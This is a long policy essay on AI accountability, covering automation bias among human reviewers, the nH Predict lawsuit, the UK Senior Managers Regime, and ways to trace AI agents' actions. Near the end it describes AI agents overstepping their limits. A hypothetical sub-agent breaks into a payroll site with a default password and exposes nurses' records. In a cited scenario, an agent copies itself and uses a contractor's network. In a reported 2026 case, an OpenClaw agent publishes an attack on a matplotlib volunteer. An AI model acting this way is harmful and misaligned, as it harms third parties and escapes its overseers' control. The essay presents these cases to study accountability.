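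In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, people chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. A company that relied on these reviewers to remove the system's bias would have kept most of it, even though a person approved each decision.

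*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Reviewers therefore seem to add most where the AI is weak, which is where an organisation has least reason to use it. However, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she stops a few disastrous or unlawful decisions, a benefit the pooled figure doesn't measure.

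### Feeling responsible and taking the blame

A reviewer may also feel that the decision isn't hers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports research on what makes drivers take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. They accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency, the feeling that they were the ones acting, did not significantly affect whether they intended to intervene. Evidently, people can acknowledge responsibility in general without becoming any readier to act.

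Larger effects appeared when people handed a task to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the dice rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they delegated the reporting by setting a general goal between accuracy and profit. The whole project included 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The results fit the idea that people find a bad act easier to live with when they act through a machine. They are only indirect evidence about the loan officer, because the project studied people who instruct machines rather than people who review them, and it measured cheating rather than feelings.

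Other people may still blame the reviewer, however little control she had or felt she had. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the crash of Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. The Airbus was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the plane switched to a mode without its usual stall protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

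Elish describes how the plane's systems then made the pilots' task harder. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

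French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's response among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that is attributed to the pilot. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but objects that it left pilots with less practice at flying and the same legal responsibility.

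In 2018, a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was glancing down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. A federal report later described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and how the car's own emergency braking did not operate while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

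### Staff targets and the nH Predict lawsuit

An American lawsuit alleges that an employer pressured its human reviewers to follow software's projections. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which older Americans receive their public health insurance from a private company. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to help plan patients' care, including their stays in nursing facilities after they leave hospital. The patients' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that managers set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the days the software projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. Healthcare Finance News attributes the 1 per cent figure to an investigation by the news site STAT.

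If the target applied to each patient, an employee would have less than five hours' leeway on a projection of 20 days. If it applied to an average, an employee who gave one patient an extra week would have to take a week from others. Either way, she could read every file carefully and still have almost no decision to make.

UnitedHealth denied the allegation in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025). Its later *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account of the work, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, apparently mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, doctors who review each patient's clinical information individually. As described, the design is sensible because it reserves denials, which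 can harm patients, for the better qualified reviewers. How well it works would still depend on how many cases each doctor received and whether the coordinators had targets that affected which cases they referred.

The court has not decided who is right, but it let the patients sue for breach of contract because their plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over more evidence but expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The order cites a Senate report from October 2024 which found that the company's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the software. The increase doesn't establish that the denials were wrong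 or that the software caused them. The complaint claims that judges reverse about 90 per cent of the denials they hear on appeal, but few patients appeal, so this is weak evidence about the denials that weren't appealed. As of 1 September 2026, the patients still had until mid-October to disclose their expert witnesses, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

The judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the pay and performance evaluation of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care, as well as papers from the internal board that reviewed its AI. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code. That seems the right priority for finding out whether the human review was real, because a staff bonus scheme can be better evidence of that than an algorithm.

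### What a reviewer would need

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from how organisations set up the work, which organisations can change. A reviewer needs the time and authority that the loan officer lacked, information that doesn't come from the system she is checking, and the freedom to disagree with that system without penalty.

There is some evidence that better interface design helps. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations alone did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses software based on staff preferences may well choose a less effective design.

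Time is the easiest condition to check. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (summarised in Ford School, 2025). Suppose a proper review of one loan application takes 12 minutes. The officer spends five minutes reading the file, four checking a doubtful fact with the applicant or the applicant's employer, two writing down her own view before she sees the score, and one comparing her view with the score and recording a reason. If interruptions leave 50 working minutes in each hour, she can review about four applications an hour, or 28 in a seven-hour day.

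The nurse's officer had 200 files, which gave her one minute and 45 seconds for each. The bank would have needed eight officers to do the job properly. If defending a disagreement to her supervisor took 15 minutes, each disagreement used up the time she had for more than eight other files. The 12 minutes are only an illustration, and reviewing a medical claim could take far longer, but any employer can time its own staff before it sets a quota.

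A bank that won't pay for eight officers could have fewer applications reviewed. It might send officers only the applications on which the system reports low confidence, but they would then miss any mistakes it made with high confidence. Also reviewing a random sample of the remaining refusals would catch a few of those mistakes and, more usefully, show how common they are.

Writers on autonomous weapons coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for human oversight that is more than nominal. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Its outcomes must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for what it does. That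 person may be a designer or a commander who was not present when the system acted.

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, doubts that control is enough. In his example, a recruiter can override an AI ranking of job candidates, but she never questions the definition of "high performer" that somebody built into it. He argues that a more reliable system makes this worse, because checking it comes to feel pointless. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, written by the founder of a company that builds AI systems, and it offers an argument but no new data. Still, the argument applies to the bank, where an officer with 12 minutes and full authority might accept without question that four addresses in three years make someone a poor risk.

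Loan officers should not each set their own standard of credit risk, because decisions would then depend on which officer an applicant got. Someone senior has to choose the standard and answer for it, and the officer's job is to notice when it produces an absurd result.

Green would put the burden on the organisation. Before adopting a system, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case. A bank could gather similar evidence by slipping old applications with known mistakes into its officers' files. Airports already test their staff this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the officers approve most of the planted mistakes, the bank should not present their signatures as a safeguard.

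## Making named executives answer for AI systems

Someone more senior than the loan officer chose the scoring system, set the cut-off and decided how many files she would get in a day. A regulator can require the bank to name that person in advance. A duty of this kind needs a written record of responsibilities with a named person for each, a standard for judging that person's conduct, and a penalty imposed on that person. British financial regulation and American securities law both contain such duties, though neither was written with AI in mind.

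### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers.

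The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the steps. Before someone takes one of the most senior posts, the firm must judge that person fit for it and a regulator must approve the appointment. The firm writes a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and combines the statements into a map of the whole firm. It must always assign certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing, to a senior manager. So if the nurse's bank buys a scoring system from a developer, its map should already show which senior manager is responsible for outsourcing.

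Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business is under control and complies with the rules. If a scoring system goes wrong, a manager who had it properly tested has a defence, but one who never asked about testing does not. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken these steps, but in 2016 it left the burden of proof with the regulators, who can fine managers, censure them publicly or ban them from the industry. A separate criminal offence, with up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

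The Certification Regime covers staff below the senior managers if they could do serious harm to the firm or its customers. The firm itself must certify each year that each of them is fit for the job.

### Signing for the accounts

The American version, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, relies on signed certifications. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they have evaluated the controls behind the figures and told the auditors about serious weaknesses.

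Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful. It is hard to prove that an officer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged with false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in the company's fraud and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

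An officer who certifies a financial report honestly but carelessly commits no crime under section 906 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whereas the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority can fine a manager for carelessness alone. This matters for AI because an executive is more likely to neglect a test than to lie about one. Financial certification also depends on agreed accounting standards and an auditor who checks the books against them. An executive who certified that a lending model was "fair" would be signing a far vaguer statement.

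### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

When the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for the British bank TSB in 2015, TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on its former owner's computers. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to build and run a new platform, and moved its customers to it over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed, and TSB did not fully resolve the disruption until December.

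The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why it fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. He was easy to identify because his statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration, and he was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He also had some power over the timing, as he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date.

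About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished. The letter also referred to assurances, some with caveats, that SABIS had received or expected from its own suppliers. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had examined these assurances critically. In the memo recommending that TSB go ahead, he gave SABIS's confirmation one paragraph and said he was satisfied TSB could rely on it. The board never received the letter. TSB had also run into problems with each group of services it moved early, but Abarca didn't ensure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

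The PRA concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It initially set the fine at £116,600, which was 15 per cent of his £777,356.86 income for the previous tax year, then cut it by 30 per cent to £81,620 because he settled early. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, this was the first penalty for breaching the conduct rules for senior managers.

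A Bank of England news release notes that the two regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million four months before Abarca's fine. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* adds that the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress. The bank's fine was about 600 times Abarca's, but it came from company funds, while his equalled about five and a half weeks of his gross pay. For an executive who saw a one in twenty chance of such a fine, the expected loss would be about £4,000. An executive may well worry less about the money than about the public finding and the likelihood that a regulator would refuse to approve them for another senior post.

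The fine also came five years after the failure, too late to help the customers who couldn't reach their accounts. And it did not settle whether a senior manager could be liable for misconduct by subordinates. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* leaves that question open and points out that the PRA criticised the assurance Abarca himself gave the board.

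### Relying on somebody else's model

The nurse's bank is in a similar position, with an AI developer in place of SABIS. If the developer writes that its scoring model is "validated for consumer lending", then on the PRA's reasoning the executive responsible should find out whether the developer has finished its tests or only expects good results, and whether those tests included people like the agency nurse. If the developer built on another company's general model, she should ask what it did to check that model. If a pilot goes badly, she should reassess the developer before extending the system. The board should see the evidence, with its caveats, as well as her opinion of it.

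A good contract would not be enough, since the PRA rejected the idea that Abarca could rely on SABIS's suppliers having contracts that met its outsourcing rules.

A bank has less access to a large AI developer than TSB had to SABIS, which belonged to the same group and built its platform for TSB. The AI developer has many customers, may refuse to explain how it trained its model, and may change the model after the bank has tested it. RPC's *AI in financial services* reports the Treasury Committee's concern that senior managers would struggle to show that they understand and control a system nobody can explain. But the bank can test what a model does without knowing how it works, for example by running old applications through it and comparing the refusals for agency workers with their repayment records. If the developer won't permit such tests or give notice of changes, the reasonable step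 may be to buy a different system.

The regulators have not specified how much of this they expect. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* describes how MPs asked the FCA in January 2026 to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, but its expectations repeat the standard more than they define it. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA wants senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their areas, seeking expertise where they need it.

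The FCA did settle that firms remain responsible for AI they get from outside suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA's publication covers third-party AI and AI embedded in other systems. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) expects the FCA to want each firm to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for their use. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems.

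### Whether personal duties change conduct

The PRA surveyed firms it regulates for its 2020 evaluation, and 94 per cent of the senior managers who replied thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Banks have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the PRA itself advised caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms concerned. The most useful figure in the evaluation comes from a separate body, the Banking Standards Board, which asks employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. The improvement is modest, and without a comparison group we can't tell what caused it.

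Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, across roughly 7,850 senior posts. Few people at a bank are in a position to discipline its chief executive, which may explain the low number better than good behaviour by senior managers does.

Lawyers expected many more fines to follow the one on Abarca. Macfarlanes counted 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022 and predicted more fines within two years. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, shows that the FCA closed 32 investigations into senior managers between the start of 2022 and late 2024. Two ended in a fine or public censure, and 28 ended without formal action. The FCA left the other two out of this count because it had dropped the suspected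 breaches partway through. Over the same period, it opened 12 new investigations in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024.

Latham & Watkins reports that the regulators think the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. A consultancy quoted in Financial Reporter's *FCA secures just one enforcement action under SMCR* had rejected that view in 2020 because so many cases closed without action. The number of penalties, two, can't show which view is right, because it could be that low whether the regime prevented misconduct or failed to punish it.

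The kind of case matters more for AI. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* recounts how a tribunal in 2025 upheld a fine and a ban on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Of the 23 investigations into senior managers that the FCA had open in late 2024, seven mainly concerned honesty, integrity or reputation, and six mainly concerned management failings or weak systems and controls. An executive who buys a bad model in good faith is much more like Abarca than Staley, and cases like Abarca's are still rare.

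There is more research on Sarbanes-Oxley, but it is no more conclusive. In the summer of 2002, American regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Hsihui Chang and colleagues found in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) that companies' market value rose when their executives did so. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no effect from the same order in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007). Share prices reflect what investors believed, so neither result shows whether the accounts became more accurate.

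Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that after the Act, companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act changed many things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of certification. But it suggests that a bank executive who had to certify her model's error rate might improve the figure by discouraging people with complicated histories from applying.

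### Pay that the company can take back

Fines come years later, if at all. Pay rules can put more of an executive's money at risk than a fine, without a regulator having to bring a case.

Suppose the nurse's bank will pay its head of lending a £400,000 bonus if she launches the scoring system this year. Testing it on agency workers first would delay the launch and reduce her bonus to £200,000. The bonus vests, meaning it becomes hers to keep, when the bank awards it at the end of the year. If she skips the test, she keeps the extra £200,000 even after the bank discovers the wrong refusals two and a half years later, by which time she may have a new employer.

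Under deferral, the bank holds back part of the bonus. If it pays £160,000 at once and the other £240,000 in four equal yearly instalments, she has received £280,000 by the time the bank discovers the problem. The bank can cancel the remaining £120,000, a step bankers call malus. Under clawback, it can also demand the return of the £280,000 she has received.

The difference can determine whether she runs the test. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the bank will discover the problem at that point and a 40 per cent chance that it never will. If she stands to lose only the £120,000, she would earn £328,000 on average by skipping the test, compared with £200,000 by running it. If she could lose the whole bonus, she would earn only £160,000 on average by skipping it, so she does better by testing. But clawback is harder to carry out than malus, because she may have spent the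 money and the bank may have to sue her for it.

The PRA already requires banks to defer part of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks. It found that between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut variable pay, but it couldn't show that the Senior Managers Regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. In 2025 British regulators shortened the deferral periods for senior bankers, which leaves less time for slow harms to appear.

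American clawback rules mostly cover misstated accounts. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley lets regulators recover a year of bonuses from a chief executive or finance chief if misconduct forces the company to restate its results, and stock exchange rules now require listed companies to recover pay after a restatement even if nobody was at fault. Mistakenly refusing the nurse a loan does not misstate the bank's accounts, so neither rule would apply. A clawback rule for AI would need a different trigger, such as a regulator's finding that the bank had deployed a system without adequate testing.

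### The British regime is getting lighter

While MPs ask how the regime applies to AI, the government is trying to halve the regime's burden on firms. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to a consultation, announced plans to remove the Certification Regime and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation, and to let the regulators decide what should replace them. The regulators made smaller changes themselves, and most took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

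In a further consultation, open until 22 January 2027, the regulators propose to end the Certification Regime. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that the regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk and intend to introduce the new rules in the second half of 2027. Firms could fill several senior posts, including head of internal audit, by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval. Legal 500's *Financial Conduct Authority And Prudential Regulation Authority Propose Significant Streamlining* (2026) explains that these appointees would still be subject to the senior managers' conduct rules, and that most of the package depends on a bill still before Parliament.

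The part of the regime used against Abarca would survive. The FCA would abolish his category of post, a catch-all for responsibilities that fit nowhere else, only at firms that the PRA does not regulate, and those firms would have to reassign the duties. The bigger loss for AI accountability would probably be below board level, where most of the people who choose, test and monitor a lending model work. Banks would no longer have to certify these staff each year, or obtain the regulatory references that carry a record of misconduct from one employer to the next.

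### Few proposals reach AI companies

The Senior Managers Regime covers the nurse's bank but not the developer that sold the bank the model. Very few proposals would make a named executive at an AI developer personally answerable for the developer's systems.

California came closest with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit statements of compliance signed by a senior officer. An early draft would have allowed prosecutors to charge officers who lied in these statements with perjury. The bill's sponsor removed that provision, but the governor still vetoed the bill. SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025, fines the company up to $1 million for a violation but does not fine executives personally. In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would require businesses that develop,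 deploy or use AI to appoint an "AI officer". The bill left any penalties to later regulations, and the government has not adopted it.

Bills with criminal penalties tend to target particular products. The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would impose fines of up to $100,000 for offering chatbots that draw children into sexual conversations or encourage suicide. A Tennessee bill introduced that December would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or to form an emotional relationship with a user. These offences apply to people who knew or ignored what a product would do, so neither would probably cover an executive who merely failed to order a test.

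Existing company law may hold some executives responsible for how they use AI. In *AI in the boardroom*, Davison (2026) reports a consultancy's warning that South African directors who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision risk personal liability.

Applying the British model to AI developers would take more than naming responsible executives. Banks need a licence to operate, so a regulator can refuse to approve their executives and can demand their documents. AI developers generally need no such licence. The PRA also had outsourcing rules to enforce, and Abarca's offence was failing to ensure that TSB followed them. A duty to take "reasonable steps" to comply has little effect where hardly any rules exist, so a law naming a responsible executive at an AI developer would also have to set out what the developer must do.

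### Scapegoats, paperwork and recruitment

A named executive, like the loan officer, can end up taking the blame for decisions she had little power over. Imagine that the nurse's bank appoints a chief AI officer, gives her a staff of three, and lets the head of lending overrule her whenever a launch is due. When the refusals come to light, she is the person named on the responsibilities map, so she becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for a launch she could not stop. The remedy is to attach the duty to whoever can stop the launch, which at this bank is the head of lending. Merging senior posts carries a similar danger. Some respondents to the government's consultation warned that having fewer posts could leave gaps or load too much responsibility on the people who remain.

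Naming one person does not have to excuse everyone else. The PRA treats individual accountability as additional to the board's responsibility, and in TSB's case it punished both the bank and the executive.

Executives who know that a regulator may examine their "reasonable steps" will also want a record of them, and will ask their subordinates for signed assurances. Some of this paperwork is worthless. Firms told the government that the annual certificate had become a formality that added little to what they already recorded. The TSB case gives executives some reason to do more than collect documents, because the PRA fined Abarca for relying on one from his supplier. An unread file is less useful as a defence if the regulator asks what the evidence showed and what the executive did about it.

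Finally, good candidates may refuse a job that puts their savings and reputation at risk, or banks may cautiously appoint people who resemble their predecessors. Several firms raised the second concern with the PRA in 2020, but the PRA also found that initial nervousness about the regime had faded. There is little evidence on who turned jobs down. The low number of penalties suggests that careful executives have had little to fear so far, which helps banks recruit but weakens the deterrent. If an executive refuses to take responsibility for a lending model because nobody will let her test it, her refusal warns the bank that the model may be unsafe to rely on.

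## Tracing an AI agent's actions to a responsible party

The regulator could hold TSB's chief information officer to account because the bank had written down his responsibilities in advance. A person harmed by an AI agent may know only that some software caused the harm. To hold anyone responsible, she has to find out whose software it was, who set it to work, and whether it stayed within its instructions.

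### From an instruction to a harmed stranger

Suppose the nurse's bank uses an AI agent to verify applicants' incomes. At 10.02 one morning, a loan officer asks it to confirm what the nurse earns. The agent starts a sub-agent, which runs on another company's model, to get her payslips. The sub-agent finds the payroll website of her nursing agency, tries the default password, and signs in at 10.09. It copies the pay records of 3,000 nurses into a folder that anyone on the internet can open, then shuts down.

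The nursing agency has never dealt with the bank. Its own records show a sign-in with a valid password from a rented server. To get from there to a person, an investigator would need something like this:

| | Officer instructs agent | Agent instructs sub-agent | Sub-agent signs in to payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Bank agent 12 | Sub-agent 12-4, with its model and version | Sub-agent 12-4 |
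| Authorising person | The loan officer | The loan officer, through agent 12 | None |
| Scope of authority | Confirm one applicant's income | Ask her employer for her payslips | Exceeded |
| Expiry of authority | 6 p.m. | 10.30 a.m. | Still valid |
| Log entry | Her exact words and the time | The task as the agent worded it, and the time | The site, the files copied and the time |

The identifier has to specify the particular running copy, because thousands of customers may use the same model and the model's name identifies only the developer. The scope distinguishes cases that look identical to the nursing agency. An investigator would start with the officer if she had written "get her payslips any way you can", and with whoever configured agent 12 if it had passed on more authority than it received. Here both instructions were narrow, so the bank has to explain why it gave the sub-agent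 open access to the internet, and the supplier has to explain how it tested the sub-agent. The nursing agency also has to account for its password.

The bank keeps this log and might want to change it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the match with the next one. The bank could hide a change by recalculating all the later codes, but if it regularly gives an outsider the latest code, the new codes won't match the outsider's copy. Even then, the method can't reveal an action that the bank's software never logged.

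### Permissions that an outsider can check

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the task of connecting every AI action to a human "thin identity". In their example, set in 2030, a man taps "Yes" when his phone offers to speed up his internet connection. His AI agent then makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI visits him because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy of the agent listed in the logs.

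One proposal is to give the main agent a master key, a secret code with which it can sign its actions. The agent can then issue tokens that give its helpers more limited permissions. For example, one helper may inspect the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. Each helper presents its token when it acts, and the bank or website it is dealing with checks the signature and refuses anything the token doesn't allow. After an incident, investigators can follow the signatures back to the master key and its owner. Software engineers already use this kind of authenticated delegation, for instance when a company lets some staff create channels on the messaging service Slack and others only read them.

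A signature shows which key was used, but not who used it. If someone steals the bank's key, whatever they sign with it will be traced to the bank. The check also works only where someone performs it. The payroll website required a password but not a token, so the sub-agent's narrow permission did not stop it.

Strangers need somewhere to look up a token to check it. Arbel and colleagues propose a national register that lists each agent organisation's owners and the public half of its keys, which anyone can use to verify a signature but not to forge one. The register could also list limits on an agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000, a particular market and an end date. Arbel and colleagues expect a lookup to take milliseconds. A web browser runs a similar check whenever it opens a secure site. An earlier proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), would attach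 an identifier to each running instance of a system, so that people dealing with it could look up relevant information.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between technical permission and legal responsibility the "legal attribution gap". Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that some system authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority had that authority. For example, if the loan officer had no right to send an agent to an applicant's employer, a valid token would not reveal this.

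To close the gap, Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person (a human or an organisation). Software would check each of the system's acts, as it happened, against contracts and laws written in a form a computer can evaluate. This is far more ambitious than a register of owners. Software can easily check a spending limit, but lawyers can argue for years over whether a precaution was reasonable. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. Even without the automated checks, a register would help considerably if it gave the nursing agency a company to sue.

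### Who may read the records

Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a credit card. A shop can check that the card is valid, but the issuer keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legally compelled to disclose it. Similarly, a business dealing with an agent would see which registered organisation the agent acted for, but not necessarily who owned that organisation. But they also say that owners must identify themselves when they register and that changes of ownership take effect only once publicly recorded. They don't explain how much of this information the public could read.

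The difference matters less to the nursing agency than having somewhere to send a complaint. A sensible arrangement would let anyone check an identifier and find where to send legal claims, and let a regulator or court order the release of the full log. The log should not be public, because it contains the nurse's income and perhaps other customers' details. But if only the bank can read it, the harmed party has to rely on the company it is accusing to share it voluntarily.

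Companies might adopt such credentials voluntarily, since businesses would prefer to deal with agents whose owners they can sue. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary adoption won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. An agent can present a false identity. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. And honest businesses may avoid checking who owns an agent, because checks cost money and not knowing protects them.

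They would therefore eventually require agents that take economically significant actions to carry credentials, and require businesses to check those credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. They also suggest a lighter version limited to areas such as finance, healthcare and driving. Either version has to deal with two problems. People who use agents would usually rather not be traceable, and starting another copy of an agent is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

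### What the OpenClaw record lacked

Without such records, the operator of an OpenClaw agent that attacked a volunteer in 2026 stayed unidentified for more than a week. The volunteer helped maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Nguyen and colleagues write that the agent wrote and published its attack faster than any human overseer could have intervened.

The agent had an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, as well as a blog and an account on X. It described itself as "a scientific coding specialist". None of these identifiers led to a person. GitHub presumably had an email address for the account, but the volunteer had no quick way to get it.

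He also could not see what authority the agent had. Its operator might have told it to attack critics, only to contribute code, or to do whatever it thought useful, and each instruction would justify a very different judgement of the operator. Neither observers nor the operator could determine why the agent wrote the attack. A fuller log might have helped, but a record of instructions and actions would not necessarily explain why a language model took one action rather than another.

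People have long used fake online accounts to smear opponents, and investigators look for the person behind them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in this case the human-seeming identity came from the software's default settings, which encourage the agent to think of itself as more than a chatbot. Comments supporting the agent appeared mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog, where readers saw its version of events first.

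Besides the operator, others who might also have been responsible were the developers of OpenClaw and its plug-ins, the company whose model it used and the websites that hosted it. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability for the software. A licence generally binds the people who accept it, so it might not stop an outsider from suing, but he would still have to show which of these parties had done something wrong.

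A rule requiring GitHub to check agents' credentials would have helped if GitHub had known that the account belonged to an agent. Arbel and colleagues say that their proposal puts no new burden on people acting for themselves. An agent can therefore avoid the check by posing as a person, and a website can prevent this only by asking people to prove that they are human. Many programmers contribute under pseudonyms, some for good reasons, and they would be worse off if every site demanded proof. Requiring agent software to attach a credential by default would not burden them. Careless operators could then be traced, though a determined one could remove the credential.

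### When nobody did anything wrong

Now suppose the bank's records are complete and everyone took reasonable care. The officer gave a narrow instruction, the bank and the supplier tested their agents thoroughly, and the sub-agent still broke into the payroll site. The break-in can be traced to several people, but none of them seems to deserve blame.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would produce cases where nobody can fairly be blamed. The maker of an ordinary machine can answer for it because they can predict what it will do. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, nobody can predict that behaviour even in principle, so nobody has the knowledge and control that blame requires. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer robots* (2007). An AI researcher interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues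 raised the same doubt about a model that has learned from new data for six months since its developer set it up.

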